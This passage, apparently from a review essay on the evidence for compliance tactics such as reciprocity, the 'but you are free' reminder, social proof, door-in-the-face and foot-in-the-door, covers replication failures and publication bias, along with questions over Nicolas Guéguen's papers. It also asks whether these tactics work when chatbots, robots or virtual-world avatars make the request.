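Charities use the tactic when they enclose a pen or some coins with an appeal, but it is less reliable than Regan's experiment suggests. *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, a field experiment at a public university, starts from the possibility that donors dislike such gifts because they want their money to go to the cause. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that thank-you gifts reduced giving among existing donors.

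Whether a tactic appears to work also depends on which outcome is measured. *Coins Are Cold and Cards Are Caring*, a set of seven studies, found that people were more likely to open and read a letter containing coins, and that coins raised the response rate among potential new donors. But the return on the money spent fell significantly. A fundraiser who looked only at the response rate would recommend a tactic that might cost the charity more than it was worth.

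Favours and gifts before a request have no good pooled estimate to compare with the others. None of the 21 systematic reviews that Saeri and colleagues found is about this tactic.

A favour can be a good reason to say yes. Someone who spent a weekend helping you move house has a fair claim on your next free Saturday. When a favour is used as a tactic, however, the requester does it to create a debt and then decides how the recipient should repay it. The recipient had no chance to refuse this bargain because they didn't know about it when they accepted the favour.

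Reciprocity is hard to label in chatbot conversations because nearly everything a useful chatbot does is a favour of some kind. If a judge counted it whenever help came before a request, almost every request at the end of a long chat would qualify. A narrower rule would count it only when the chatbot mentions its help while asking for something, as in "I've spent an hour on your essay, so would you leave a review?" That message is also misleading, because it suggests that the chatbot gave up an hour it could have spent on something else.

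### "But you are free to refuse"

In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (Guéguen and Pascual, 2000), four experimenters asked 80 people in a mall for coins for the bus. With half of them, the experimenter added, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Of the 40 people who heard the plain request, 4 gave something, compared with 19 of the 40 who also heard the reminder.

Those who gave also gave more after the reminder, with a mean of 7.05 francs against 3.25 without it. The gifts totalled about 134 francs with the reminder and 13 without it. Agreement, mean gift and total therefore all rose in this experiment, unlike in some studies of "even a penny". However, the mean of 3.25 francs comes from only four people. A bus ticket cost 6.80 francs, so people who agreed after the reminder may simply have paid the fare.

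Later meta-analyses found smaller average effects than the founding experiment. A 2013 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter covered 42 studies with more than 22,000 people and found that the reminder doubled the chance of a yes, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), a newer meta-analysis of 52 experiments, found an average difference between groups of 0.44 standard deviations (g = 0.44). This corresponds to an r of about .21, roughly half the effect in the founding experiment. The reminder worked better face to face than in other kinds of contact.

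Fillon and colleagues judged only seven of the studies to be at low risk of bias. Those studies averaged g = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with no effect and also with one nearly as large as the overall average. Alexandre Pascual, who helped to introduce the tactic in 2000, is a co-author, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to have shaped this result. Until there are more careful studies, 0.21 is best treated as an upper estimate.

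Guéguen and Pascual offered four possible explanations for why people are more likely to agree when reminded that they are free to refuse. The reminder might make people feel freer and so more committed to what they choose, or make them think about their duty to help others. It might also lead them to see the decision as their own, or make them feel guilty about refusing. Later work adds that a request from a stranger feels like an imposition, and that the reminder reduces the urge to push back (reactance).

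Experiments with a more intrusive request cast some doubt on the idea that people feel freer when told they can refuse. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, had an experimenter ask students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room. In earlier experiments with this request, telling people they could refuse had not made them feel any freer to do so. The new experiments compared telling people they could refuse with also giving them words to use, such as "I'd rather not".

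| Experiment | What students heard | Felt free to refuse (1 to 7) | Handed over the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (174 students) | They could refuse | 4.25 | 80% |
| First (174 students) | How to refuse | 4.71 | 70% |
| Second (323 students) | They could refuse | 4.51 | 83% |
| Second (323 students) | How to refuse | 4.83 | 78% |

In both experiments, students who heard how to refuse felt freer and slightly fewer of them complied, but neither difference in compliance was statistically significant. Schlund and colleagues think most people already know they are allowed to say no but have difficulty finding a polite way to do it, which a simple reminder doesn't help with.

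The tactic is hard to classify because the reminder is true, openly stated and relevant to a person's decision, but gives her no reason to say yes. If the reminder raises agreement from 10% to 48%, something other than an argument has persuaded people.

How to classify a reminder of freedom depends on why it works. Suppose a woman would have refused a request for bus fare only because she resents strangers telling her what to do. A reminder that she is free to refuse may ease her resentment and help her consider the request on its merits. But if the reminder works by making her feel guilty, because she would have only herself to blame for refusing, it is closer to pressure. Nobody has established which of these happens, and it may differ between people.

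An ordinary reminder that people are free to refuse is probably not manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't misrepresent anything or seem likely to make people decide worse. It would be different if a chatbot told Nadia that she was free to refuse and then asked again every time she did. An easy way to say no, such as a "No, thanks" button next to the one for donating, is a useful sign that people really are free to refuse.

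### Social proof, authority and scarcity

In *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?*, Pascual, Salanova and colleagues compared social proof with the reminder of freedom. Experimenters in Shanghai and Bordeaux asked 628 passers-by to donate to a cancer charity. Some people heard that many others had already donated, some that they were free to refuse, some heard both, and the rest heard only the request.

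Compared with the plain request, the odds ratio was 1.91 for social proof and 2.63 for the reminder of freedom. People who heard both were no more likely to give than people who heard neither. In a second experiment with 1,576 people in Tunisia, France and Moldova, the combination again did no better than either tactic alone. Pascual and colleagues suggest that the two work against each other, because social proof adds outside pressure while the reminder encourages people to follow their own wishes. Given these results, an evaluator can't assume that a message with two tactics is twice as influential as a message with one.

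The method may have made the tactics look more effective than they were. The experimenters excluded anyone who walked away before hearing the whole request, and the tactics made the request longer, so more unwilling people may have dropped out of the groups that heard them. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the combined message was the longest and showed no benefit in the first experiment.

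Saeri and colleagues report a pooled effect of r = .22, from 40 comparisons, for seeing somebody else behave generously, which is closely related to social proof. Seeing a person give is more vivid than reading that "many people" have given, so the effect of a sentence in a chat is probably smaller. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, starts from the observation that norms sometimes affect giving and sometimes don't. Attention may be one reason, since Cialdini and Goldstein conclude that norms guide behaviour only when people have them in mind at the time. They also distinguish what people typically do from what they typically approve of, and the two can conflict.

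Other people's choices are often good evidence, especially when those people have information that you lack. A full restaurant is probably better than the empty one next door. The evidence is weaker when people are copying each other, and worthless when the claim about what they chose is false.

Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on rank. In the most famous experiment on authority, by Stanley Milgram, a man in a lab coat told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants went up to the maximum shock. Cialdini and Goldstein note that some scholars stress the man had expertise as well as rank, so the experiment doesn't show which one led people to obey. Few later studies of obedience have measured behaviour in experiments, probably because of ethical limits on such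 research.

A chatbot has no rank over its users, so expertise is the more relevant kind of authority for AI systems. Following a real expert is usually sensible, and a claim to expertise is manipulative mainly when it is false. Cialdini and Goldstein describe work by Sagarin and colleagues on advertisements with fake experts. The best protection was to show people that such advertisements had fooled them and then give them simple rules for spotting the fakes.

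In a 1975 experiment on scarcity by Worchel, Lee and Adewole, people rated identical biscuits as more desirable when they came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten. The experiment measured how much people liked the biscuits, not whether they agreed to a request. None of Saeri and colleagues' reviews covers scarcity or authority, so neither has a pooled figure to compare with those for the other tactics.

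Cialdini says in *Influence* that each of his principles can produce "automatic, mindless compliance", meaning that people say yes without thinking first. But these tactics don't always bypass reasoning, because the same sentence about how few rooms are left can prompt one person to check and another to book at once. Experiments that record only whether people say yes can't distinguish these two responses.

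### Tactics that use surprise

A few tactics depend more clearly on catching people off guard. Jerry Burger tested one of them, called that's-not-all, at a bake sale in 1986. Sellers told some customers that a cupcake cost 75 cents, paused for a few seconds while a colleague interrupted, and then added two cookies for the same price. Guéguen and Pascual report that 73% of these customers bought the package, compared with 40% of those who heard the whole offer at once.

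Customers may have felt they should return the seller's generosity, or they may have compared the final offer with the worse one they heard first. Cialdini and Goldstein also describe evidence that people respond to the appearance of a bargain without much thought. The tactic can backfire if the first price is so high that the customer rejects it immediately.

In a 1999 study of the disrupt-then-reframe tactic, Davis and Knowles sold holiday cards door to door and told some people that the price was "three hundred pennies… that's three dollars. It's a bargain." More people bought the cards than when the sellers gave the price only in dollars. Neither the odd price nor the remark about a bargain increased sales on its own. The proposed explanation is that the odd price interrupts a person's usual resistance to a salesperson, which leaves her more open to the claim that follows. If this is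 right, the tactic is a much clearer case of bypassing reasoning than a reminder that one may refuse, even though the stated price is accurate.

Fear-then-relief works in a similar way. Dolinski and Nawrat put papers that looked like parking tickets on illegally parked cars in Poland. Drivers who thought they had a ticket, and then found it was only an advertisement, were more likely to agree to a request than drivers who had not been worried or who were still worried. The researchers think the relieved drivers were too busy thinking about their narrow escape to consider the request properly.

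The pique technique also uses surprise, but possibly to the opposite effect. The requester asks for an odd amount, such as 17 cents. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* found an average effect on agreement of r = .27 over 17 comparisons, larger than the averages for "even a penny" and for the reminder of freedom. As with those tactics, the effect may depend on the setting. Saeri and colleagues point out that the largest of the experiments involved a request for only $3, and doubt whether asking for $1,017 would work better than asking for $1,000.

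The usual explanation is that people refuse beggars and collectors out of habit, and an odd amount, such as 17 cents, interrupts the habit by making them wonder, and sometimes ask, what the money is for. The tactic worked better when the requester gave a reason, which suggests that at least some people listened to it.

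## Which findings have replicated?

Most of the original experiments were small, and striking results are easier to publish. The best check on such a result is a direct replication, which repeats the experiment as closely as possible with new people. Most later studies of compliance tactics are looser, keeping the general idea but changing the request, the setting or the wording. When one of these studies succeeds, it suggests that the tactic works in more than one situation, but when one fails, the tactic's supporters can attribute the failure to whatever changed.

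| Tactic | Direct replication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Door-in-the-face | Germany, published in 2021 | Succeeded, with a smaller effect |
| Foot-in-the-door | Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and 2013 | Worked in one of four tests |
| Social proof (hotel towels) | Germany, published in 2014 | No better than a standard message |
| Low-ball | None on record | |
| "Even a penny will help" | None on record | |
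| "But you are free" | None on record | |

A blank doesn't count against a tactic. Similarly, according to the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of replications, a missing entry means that nobody has indexed an attempt to replicate the study, not that an attempt failed.

### Door-in-the-face and foot-in-the-door

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated the last of the three 1975 door-in-the-face experiments. They approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and used the original requests, including the two-year commitment to young offenders and the two-hour trip to the zoo. Hypothes.is' *27 Matching Annotations* (2021), a reader's notes that quote the paper, gives the compliance rates.

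| What people heard | Agreed to the zoo trip in 1975 | Agreed in Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year request, which they refused, then the zoo trip | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| The zoo trip alone | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| A similar small request, then the zoo trip | 33.3% | 29.6% |

The tactic worked again, but its advantage over the plain request fell from about 21 percentage points to 13, or from a correlation of about .21 to .13. The 13-point advantage is statistically significant, though not by much (p = .034). The original experiment had only 72 students, so its estimate was imprecise. The new correlation is very close to the average of .14 for verbal compliance in Feeley's 2025 review.

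Genschow and colleagues left out people who accepted the two-year request. These were presumably the most helpful people in their group, so excluding them should have made the tactic look slightly weaker, if anything. The sample is a more serious limit, because the participants were students, 317 of them women, and only people who stopped to talk could take part. The result also contrasts with Marlone Henderson's experiments, which used different requests and found no advantage for door-in-the-face over asking outright.

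Foot-in-the-door has replicated less well. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's experiment in Poland and Ukraine, run in 2003 and again in 2013. The tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Compliance also dropped over the decade. According to the paper, nobody has obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's since.

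Three failures in four tests are hard to reconcile with the original result, but they don't show that the tactic has no effect. They would be unsurprising if the effect is modest and the samples are small. Freedman and Fraser's telephone study had 36 people per group. With two groups of that size and a true effect of r = .17, the 1984 estimate for good conditions, an experiment would reach significance only about 30% of the time.

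### The other tactics

The original low-ball experiment seems to have no direct replication. The nearest evidence comes from later experiments that used the same basic procedure. Burger and Caputo's review lists three by Burger and Petty from 1981, in which the tactic raised compliance by 27 to 35 percentage points. Each experiment had only 15 or 20 people per group, and Burger co-authored both the experiments and the review.

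Nobody seems to have directly replicated Cialdini and Schroeder's doorstep collection or the experiment in which people asked for bus fare in a mall. Schlund and colleagues preregistered their second experiment on freedom to refuse, which means they recorded their plan before they collected the data. Preregistration is one safeguard of a good replication. But the experiment compared two ways of telling people that they could refuse and had no group that heard neither, so it can't show whether a reminder raises compliance.

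The best-known field studies of social proof tested cards asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. In *A Room with a Viewpoint* (2008), Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius found that 44% of guests reused their towels when the card said that most guests did, compared with 35% when it made a standard appeal to protect the environment. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) tried similar cards in two German hotels. Guests reused towels more often with a card than without one, but cards saying that most other guests reused their towels did no better than the standard appeal. Reuse was already high, which left less room for improvement.

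Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) combined seven experiments on hotel towel reuse, using a Bayesian method that measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. They concluded that the experiments together strongly supported the effect of social proof, although several had looked inconclusive on their own. This is a good reason not to count every non-significant result as a failure, but the analysis covers only experiments that researchers chose to report.

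Research on donations is less encouraging. UK Fundraising describes a 2026 working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues on which findings about giving replicate. Messages such as "most people give X" had much weaker effects when retested, or none. Moral appeals did not reliably change behaviour, although people with stronger prosocial values do give more. Asking people face to face reliably raised more money.

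The discouraging result for thank-you gifts, from the same paper, is weak evidence about favours in general. A donor may resent paying for the charity's gift, whereas the students in Dennis Regan's experiment had no reason to think that their soft drinks were paid for with the raffle money.

### Why a meta-analysis cannot replace a replication

Repeating an experiment is useful even after a meta-analysis has combined 40, because those 40 are unlikely to be a fair sample of all the experiments that researchers have run. Experiments that find no effect are harder to publish, and researchers are less likely to write them up.

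Suppose a tactic has a true effect of only r = .05, and many researchers test it with 100 people each. Their estimates will scatter around .05, typically missing it by about .10. An estimate has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, and only about seven experiments in a hundred will reach that in the tactic's favour. The table shows the average a reader would find under three publishing rules.

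| Experiments that get published | Average r with 100 people each | Average r with 1,000 people each |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | .05 | .05 |
| Every significant success and a tenth of the rest | .12 | .08 |
| Only significant successes | .24 | .08 |

With small experiments and the strictest publication rule, the published effect is nearly five times the true one. Even under the milder rule, it is more than double the true effect, which makes it about the size of the averages reported for several compliance tactics. Large experiments inflate the effect less because they can detect a small effect without overestimating it by chance. Adding more small studies makes the average more precise but leaves it too high, because each new study has to meet the same rule to be published.

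Flexible analysis adds to the problem. A researcher who tests "even a penny will help" can look at how many people gave, how much each donor gave and the total raised. If the phrase had no effect and the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 14%, not 5%. The outcomes are related, so the real figure would be lower, but choices about whom to exclude and when to stop collecting data can raise it. Frankenbach's dissertation describes simulations he published with Malte Friese, in which such choices and selective publication together produced a significant pooled effect when the true effect was zero.

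The evidence that reminding people they are free to refuse increases compliance may be much weaker than it looks. Fillon and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.44 across 19,528 people, with a fairly narrow confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.51. But they also used z-curve, a method that estimates from the published significant results how often studies like these, including unpublished ones, would reach significance. The estimate was 6%, compared with the 5% that would reach significance by chance if the tactic had no effect.

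The R-index, another measure of replicability, was also very low, at about 10%. Fillon and colleagues add that most recent studies of the tactic were too small to detect even the effect Carpenter reported in 2013. Their average for the seven studies at low risk of bias, g = 0.11, is the closest thing to a corrected estimate, although it comes from selecting better studies, not from correcting statistically for missing ones. A direct replication with several thousand people would be more informative than another review.

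### Papers by Nicolas Guéguen

A meta-analysis also depends on whether researchers carried out the original experiments as described. This has become a particular concern for compliance research because of Nicolas Guéguen, a marketing professor at the Université de Bretagne-Sud in France. He helped introduce the reminder of freedom and has published many field experiments on requests.

Nick Brown and James Heathers, two researchers who look for errors in published data, began examining his work in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Paper about “sexual intent” of women wearing red retracted* (2022), in 2017 they published a report on problems in ten of his papers. Their objections included statistical errors, ethical problems and results that looked too regular to have come from the experiments described. In the paper on red clothing, some averages and standard deviations were mathematically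 impossible for groups of the reported size.

The journal notices vary in how serious they are and in whether they concern compliance at all:

- **2019:** the *International Review of Social Psychology* published expressions of concern about five papers and left the status of a sixth unchanged.
- **2024:** *Social Influence* prepared expressions of concern about four papers, according to Retraction Watch's *bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024). One paper tested whether people give more to someone who already holds a few coins.
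- **2025:** *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five papers, two of them on whether touching people makes them more likely to grant a request.

The 2019 case is the most directly relevant to the tactics in this literature. Darnon and Klein (2019), the journal's editors, explain that they asked the psychologist Hans IJzerman to investigate six papers, and that four independent methodologists checked the statistics. One paper tested foot-in-the-door by e-mail or on a website, one tested the reminder of freedom, and one combined the two tactics. The investigation found errors in all six papers. In four, including the one that combined the tactics, the errors were serious enough that the findings might be unreliable.

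IJzerman's report recommended retracting two papers, one on mimicry and one on the effect of a teacher's name, and raised suspicions of misconduct in both. Darnon and Klein decided against retraction, arguing that the papers were old, research standards had changed, and misconduct was hard to establish with enough certainty. Guéguen replied to the final report but did not agree to make his reply public. Alexandre Pascual, his co-author on the freedom paper, answered the investigators' questions and wrote a correction.

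Editors retracted the five papers in 2025 for reasons including implausible methods, missing ethics approval and "implausible" or "incorrectly analyzed" data, as Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports. Brown, a critic, thinks similar problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers, perhaps a hundred or more, but no journal or university has confirmed this estimate. Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, although Retraction Watch's *In 2014 a study claimed high heels made women more attractive* (2019) notes that the university had also asked for two retractions. None of the notices described here covers the 2000 mall experiment.

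Nobody seems to have published a version of any of the meta-analyses that excludes Guéguen's papers. Readers can do this themselves for low-ball, because Burger and Caputo report the results of every experiment. Three of their 19 comparisons come from papers by Guéguen and colleagues. The table shows the effect of leaving them out.

| Low-ball experiments | Complied after low-ball | Complied with plain request | Odds ratio, comparing within each experiment |
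|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 52.6% | 31.8% | about 2.8 |
| Without the three | 53.7% | 33.7% | about 2.8 |

The low-ball result doesn't depend on Guéguen's data, but it could still depend on selective publication, which leaving out one researcher doesn't correct. It is more important to check whether the reminder-of-freedom result depends on his data, because he helped start that research. Fillon and colleagues have made their materials public, so this would be fairly easy to check.

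### A failed test of cognitive dissonance

Some explanations of why tactics work are also in doubt. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs, and often change the beliefs to reduce the discomfort. In the standard induced-compliance test, an experimenter gets participants to write an essay against their own opinion. Some are told that the decision is theirs, and others get little choice. The theory predicts that participants who feel they had a choice will change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

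*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who write an essay against their own view change their attitudes more when they feel they chose to write it. The study included 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups, but the two groups together differed from people who wrote a neutral essay. Writing the arguments therefore seems to have changed people's minds, while feeling that they had chosen to write them had no detectable additional effect.

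Defenders of the theory replied that the experiment hadn't made people in the low-choice group feel unfree. On average, these participants rated their freedom at the middle of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that the essays were too long, or that a short task beforehand had distracted people. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

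In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer than the replication's, and that researchers still took those results as support for the theory. They note that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. For example, people with strong opinions might both feel less free when writing against them and be less willing to change them. If a task as minor as the short one removes the effect, the effect can hardly be common in everyday life, where people are nearly always doing something beforehand.

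The earlier evidence was also much weaker than its quantity suggests. Sleegers and colleagues found an average of about 17 people per group in 104 studies of this type. They calculate that a study would need 86 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology. None of the earlier studies had that many, and none was preregistered. The objection about choice is reasonable, but the earlier studies are too small to show that it explains the result, so that would take a new experiment.

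This makes it riskier to explain foot-in-the-door by saying that a small favour creates dissonance if the person then refuses a larger one. It also counts somewhat against self-perception theory, which also predicts that people learn more about themselves from what they do freely. The low-ball tactic is less affected. Burger and Caputo report that its discoverers considered dissonance in 1978 but rejected it in favour of commitment to the action, partly because the tactic worked only when people had a free choice at the start.

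The experiment leaves open whether any of the tactics work, because Vaidis and colleagues measured participants' opinions after they wrote an essay, not their answers to a later request. If signing a petition makes a householder more likely to donate, the charity benefits whether the cause is dissonance, politeness or something unknown. An evaluator who relies on dissonance to predict when a chatbot's tactic will work has more reason to be concerned than the charity does.

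### Comparison with the rest of social science

These results are fairly typical. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration replicated only about a quarter of the social psychology findings it tested, according to Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In research on giving, Bekkers and colleagues found that about 60% of replications reached the same conclusion as the original. But fewer than 1% of publications in that field were replications, and researchers don't choose at random which findings to repeat.

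The replication rate also depends on the definition of success. In a recent replication project covering psychology, economics, marketing, political science and other fields, correlations shrank by about 58%, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. The German door-in-the-face study would count as a success if the test were a significant effect in the same direction, but it would look less impressive if the test were an effect of the same size, since the correlation fell by about a third.

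Bekkers and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in published papers on giving. Of the papers they could check automatically, 46% had at least one statistical error, and in 13% an error changed whether a result was significant. About 70% of these more serious errors favoured the researchers' own hypothesis, whereas careless mistakes should favour it only about half the time. Retractions were very rare, with 36 between 2007 and 2022, which could mean that the field has few bad papers or that few people look for them.

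Some psychologists think that failed replications make the field look worse than it is. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice argue that replications can fail for reasons other than flawed original studies, and that participants in large multi-site studies may not be very engaged. Low engagement is a plausible explanation when people fill in a long questionnaire for course credit, but it is less convincing for experiments on requests. Many of these take place in the street or at the front door, with people who don't know they are in a study and have to decide whether to give up their own money or time.

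## Do the tactics work when a machine makes the request?

In most of the founding experiments, a person made the request, usually face to face. Anyone who labels a chatbot's message "door-in-the-face" and expects the published effect assumes that people respond to the tactic rather than to the person using it. That assumption is safer under some explanations of the tactics than under others.

### What each explanation predicts

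| Explanation | Tactic | Prediction when a machine asks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Foot-in-the-door | Works, because people draw conclusions from what they did, whoever asked |
| Commitment to the action | Low-ball | Works, because the decision is still the user's own |
| Commitment to the requester | Low-ball | Weak, unless a promise to a machine feels binding |
| Perceptual contrast | Door-in-the-face, that's-not-all | Works, because the amounts are the same |
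| Returning a concession or favour | Door-in-the-face, reciprocity | Weak, unless people feel they can owe a machine something |
| Guilt about refusing | Door-in-the-face | Depends on whom the user thinks she has let down |
| Concern for one's image | "Even a penny will help" | Weaker, because nobody is waiting for an answer |
| Less urge to resist pressure | "But you are free" | Weak, if a machine's request creates little pressure to begin with |

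These predictions are rough, because a chatbot usually acts for somebody. If Nadia refuses the hospice's chatbot, she can still feel guilty about the patients. She may also care how she looks, because she may suspect that the staff will read the conversation. It is harder to see why she would return a machine's concession. A volunteer who lowers his request from $200 to $10 seems to give up something he hoped for, but a chatbot has no stake in the amount.

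### Whether people treat computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even though they know that a computer isn't a person. In one test, people rated a computer's performance more highly when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used another one, as if they were being polite to it. If Nass was right, people should return a computer's favours and concessions much as they return a person's.

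Other psychologists doubted that people respond socially to something they know is a machine. In Jim Blascovich's threshold model, people respond socially to a machine only if its behaviour is so realistic that they can't tell it from a person's. Some philosophers have suggested that any politeness people show a machine is meant for its programmer.

In 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. She suggests the effect may occur only while a technology is new. Results from one generation of machines may therefore not apply to the next. Any such effect with language models could fade as people get used to them, or it could last because the models talk far more like people than computers did in the 1990s.

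### Email and websites

Requests that a person sends online are the smallest change from face-to-face requests. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either on campus or by email, with nearly the same wording. An average of 7.2 out of ten strangers agreed on campus, compared with 0.2 by email. The students had expected about five in both cases.

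Many people probably never read the email, which is different from refusing. In another experiment, the researchers recruited people to fill in a questionnaire for $1, then asked them to proofread a document for free. They chose this design so they could question people who refused as well as people who agreed, but it also meant that everyone they counted had seen the request. About 78% agreed in person and 35% by email. People who got the email trusted the requester less and felt less empathy.

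Roghanizad and Bohns didn't vary any tactic, so their results show that email is a weak way to ask, but they don't show that tactics fail by email. Adding "even a penny will help" might double the number of donors both at the door and by email, although the email would still raise far less. A chatbot's user also differs from someone who gets an email from a stranger, because she has usually started the conversation herself.

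Guéguen and Jacob (2001) did vary a tactic in *Fund-Raising on the Web*. They emailed 1,008 people an invitation to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Some visitors saw a petition before the donation request, while others saw the donation request straight away. The petition increased compliance. *Marketing électronique*, a later activity report by Pénard, Leguel and colleagues, gives figures for the same procedure and for an online door-in-the-face, in which the website first asked visitors to help run it for two years and everyone refused.

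| What visitors met first | Opened the donation page | Clicked through to a charity |
|---|---|---|
| A petition | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| No petition | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| The two-year request | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| No two-year request | 3.5% | 1.9% |

Both tactics roughly tripled the number of people who opened the donation page. About half of those who opened it clicked through to a charity, with or without a tactic, so the tactics seem to have helped only with getting people to the page. Some who clicked through may not have donated.

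These figures may be unreliable. Nicolas Guéguen's group ran the experiments, and the journal investigation that reported in 2019 found errors in one of his papers on foot-in-the-door by email or website. The activity report also describes an experiment in which 96% of students answered an emailed questionnaire from a stranger who shared their surname, compared with 52% when the surname was different. Roghanizad and Bohns found that about 2% of people complied with a similar request. Students in 2003 received fewer unwanted emails, but that may not explain such a large gap.

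### Virtual worlds

In 2009, Eastwick and Gardner tested foot-in-the-door in There.com, an online world where players appear as animated figures called avatars. The requester first asked to take a screenshot of another player, then asked that player to teleport to a virtual Rio for a second screenshot. Players who had agreed to the first request were more likely to go to Rio than players who were asked only to go to Rio. The skin colour of the requester's avatar did not change the effect.

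*To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) reports a similar experiment in Second Life, another virtual world, except that the requester's avatar looked like either a person or an object (a flower, a balloon or a cube).

| Requester's avatar | Agreed to go to Rio when asked outright | Agreed after the small request |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 32.5% | 71.2% |
| Object | 35.8% | 39.1% |

This is hard to explain with self-perception theory, because someone who agrees to a screenshot should learn the same thing about herself whether the avatar asking is a woman or a flower. The paper's own explanation is that object avatars give players little sense that somebody is there, so agreeing to a small favour may not lead them to agree to a bigger one.

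The overall effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded the 87 of 287 players who refused the small request. Those players would probably have refused the trip to Rio too, and the control group still included players like them. If all 87 are counted as refusing the trip, 36% of players agreed to go after the small request, compared with 34.5% of those asked outright. If the refusals were spread evenly across the avatars, the rates would be about 50% for human avatars and 27% for objects, so the tactic would have raised agreement for human avatars and lowered it for objects.

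### Robots and scripted chatbots

In a virtual world, players can assume that a person controls even the flower. Experiments with robots and chatbots remove the person, but nearly all of them used machines that followed a script or chose among prepared replies.

Foot-in-the-door works fairly well when a machine makes the request. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lee and Liang found a strong effect when a robot used it. How credible the robot seemed and how well it performed made no difference, which fits the idea that the tactic works because people draw conclusions about themselves.

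An experiment published in 2021 tested the foot-in-the-door tactic with a customer-service chatbot for an online bank. Participants asked the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. It then asked some of them for a star rating before asking whether they would fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. It asked the others only about the questionnaire. Among the 153 people in the analysis, the odds of agreeing to the questionnaire were 2.5 times as high after the star rating. Giving the chatbot a name, small talk and some empathy raised the odds more, about fourfold.

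The chatbot made both requests itself, with no delay, the arrangement that backfired for Chartrand and colleagues. A star rating may be so quick that nobody felt exploited. But the researchers also excluded 22 people who declined to give a rating, and this alone could produce a result of that size. If 60 of every 100 people are willing to fill in the questionnaire, and 25 of the other 40 also decline the rating, excluding those 25 raises agreement from 60% to 80% (60 of 75). The odds ratio is then about 2.7, even though the tactic had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who received the small request, including those who declined it.

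Door-in-the-face has worked less well. Büttner and colleagues put a humanoid robot in a shopping street in Goslar, Germany, and had it ask 102 passers-by to help international students get to know German culture. The robot first asked some people for two hours a week for two years and, if they refused, asked for a single two-hour event. It asked the others only for the single event.

| What the robot asked | Agreed to two years | Agreed to one event | Agreed to either |
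|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, then one event (53 people) | 24.5% | 17.0% | 41.5% |
| One event only (49 people) | Not asked | 51.0% | 51.0% |

The tactic gave the robot no advantage. Compliance was 41.5% with the tactic and 51.0% without it, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of about 10, so a gain as large as any in the 1975 experiments is unlikely. Leaving out the people who agreed to two years, as earlier studies did, makes the tactic look harmful, with 22.5% compliance against 51.0%. Büttner and colleagues rightly distrust that comparison because it removes a quarter of the tactic group, probably the most helpful people in it.

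The oddest result is that a quarter of people agreed to give up two hours a week for two years, compared with at most 8% who agreed to the extreme request in the 1975 experiments. The robot asked people to say yes if they could imagine helping "in principle", which commits them to very little, and a promise to a robot in a shopping street may not have felt binding. Door-in-the-face depends on people refusing the first request, so it works poorly for a requester they find easy to agree with.

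Evidence on favours is mixed. In an experiment by B. J. Fogg with 76 people, described by Büttner and colleagues, a computer helped people with a task and then asked for their help in making a colour palette. People spent more time helping when the computer had been more useful to them. They may have been returning the favour, or they may just have thought the useful computer was worth helping. In another study, a robot asked people for a small favour during a game. They helped it less afterwards if it had offered money for the favour than if it had asked without paying.

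Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, found a subtler kind of reciprocity in a task where people and a robot each made visual estimates and could revise them after seeing the other's. When the robot followed people's advice, they lost confidence in its competence but were unwilling to let it see this. This looks like tact towards a machine, and it suggests that people feel they owe machines something.

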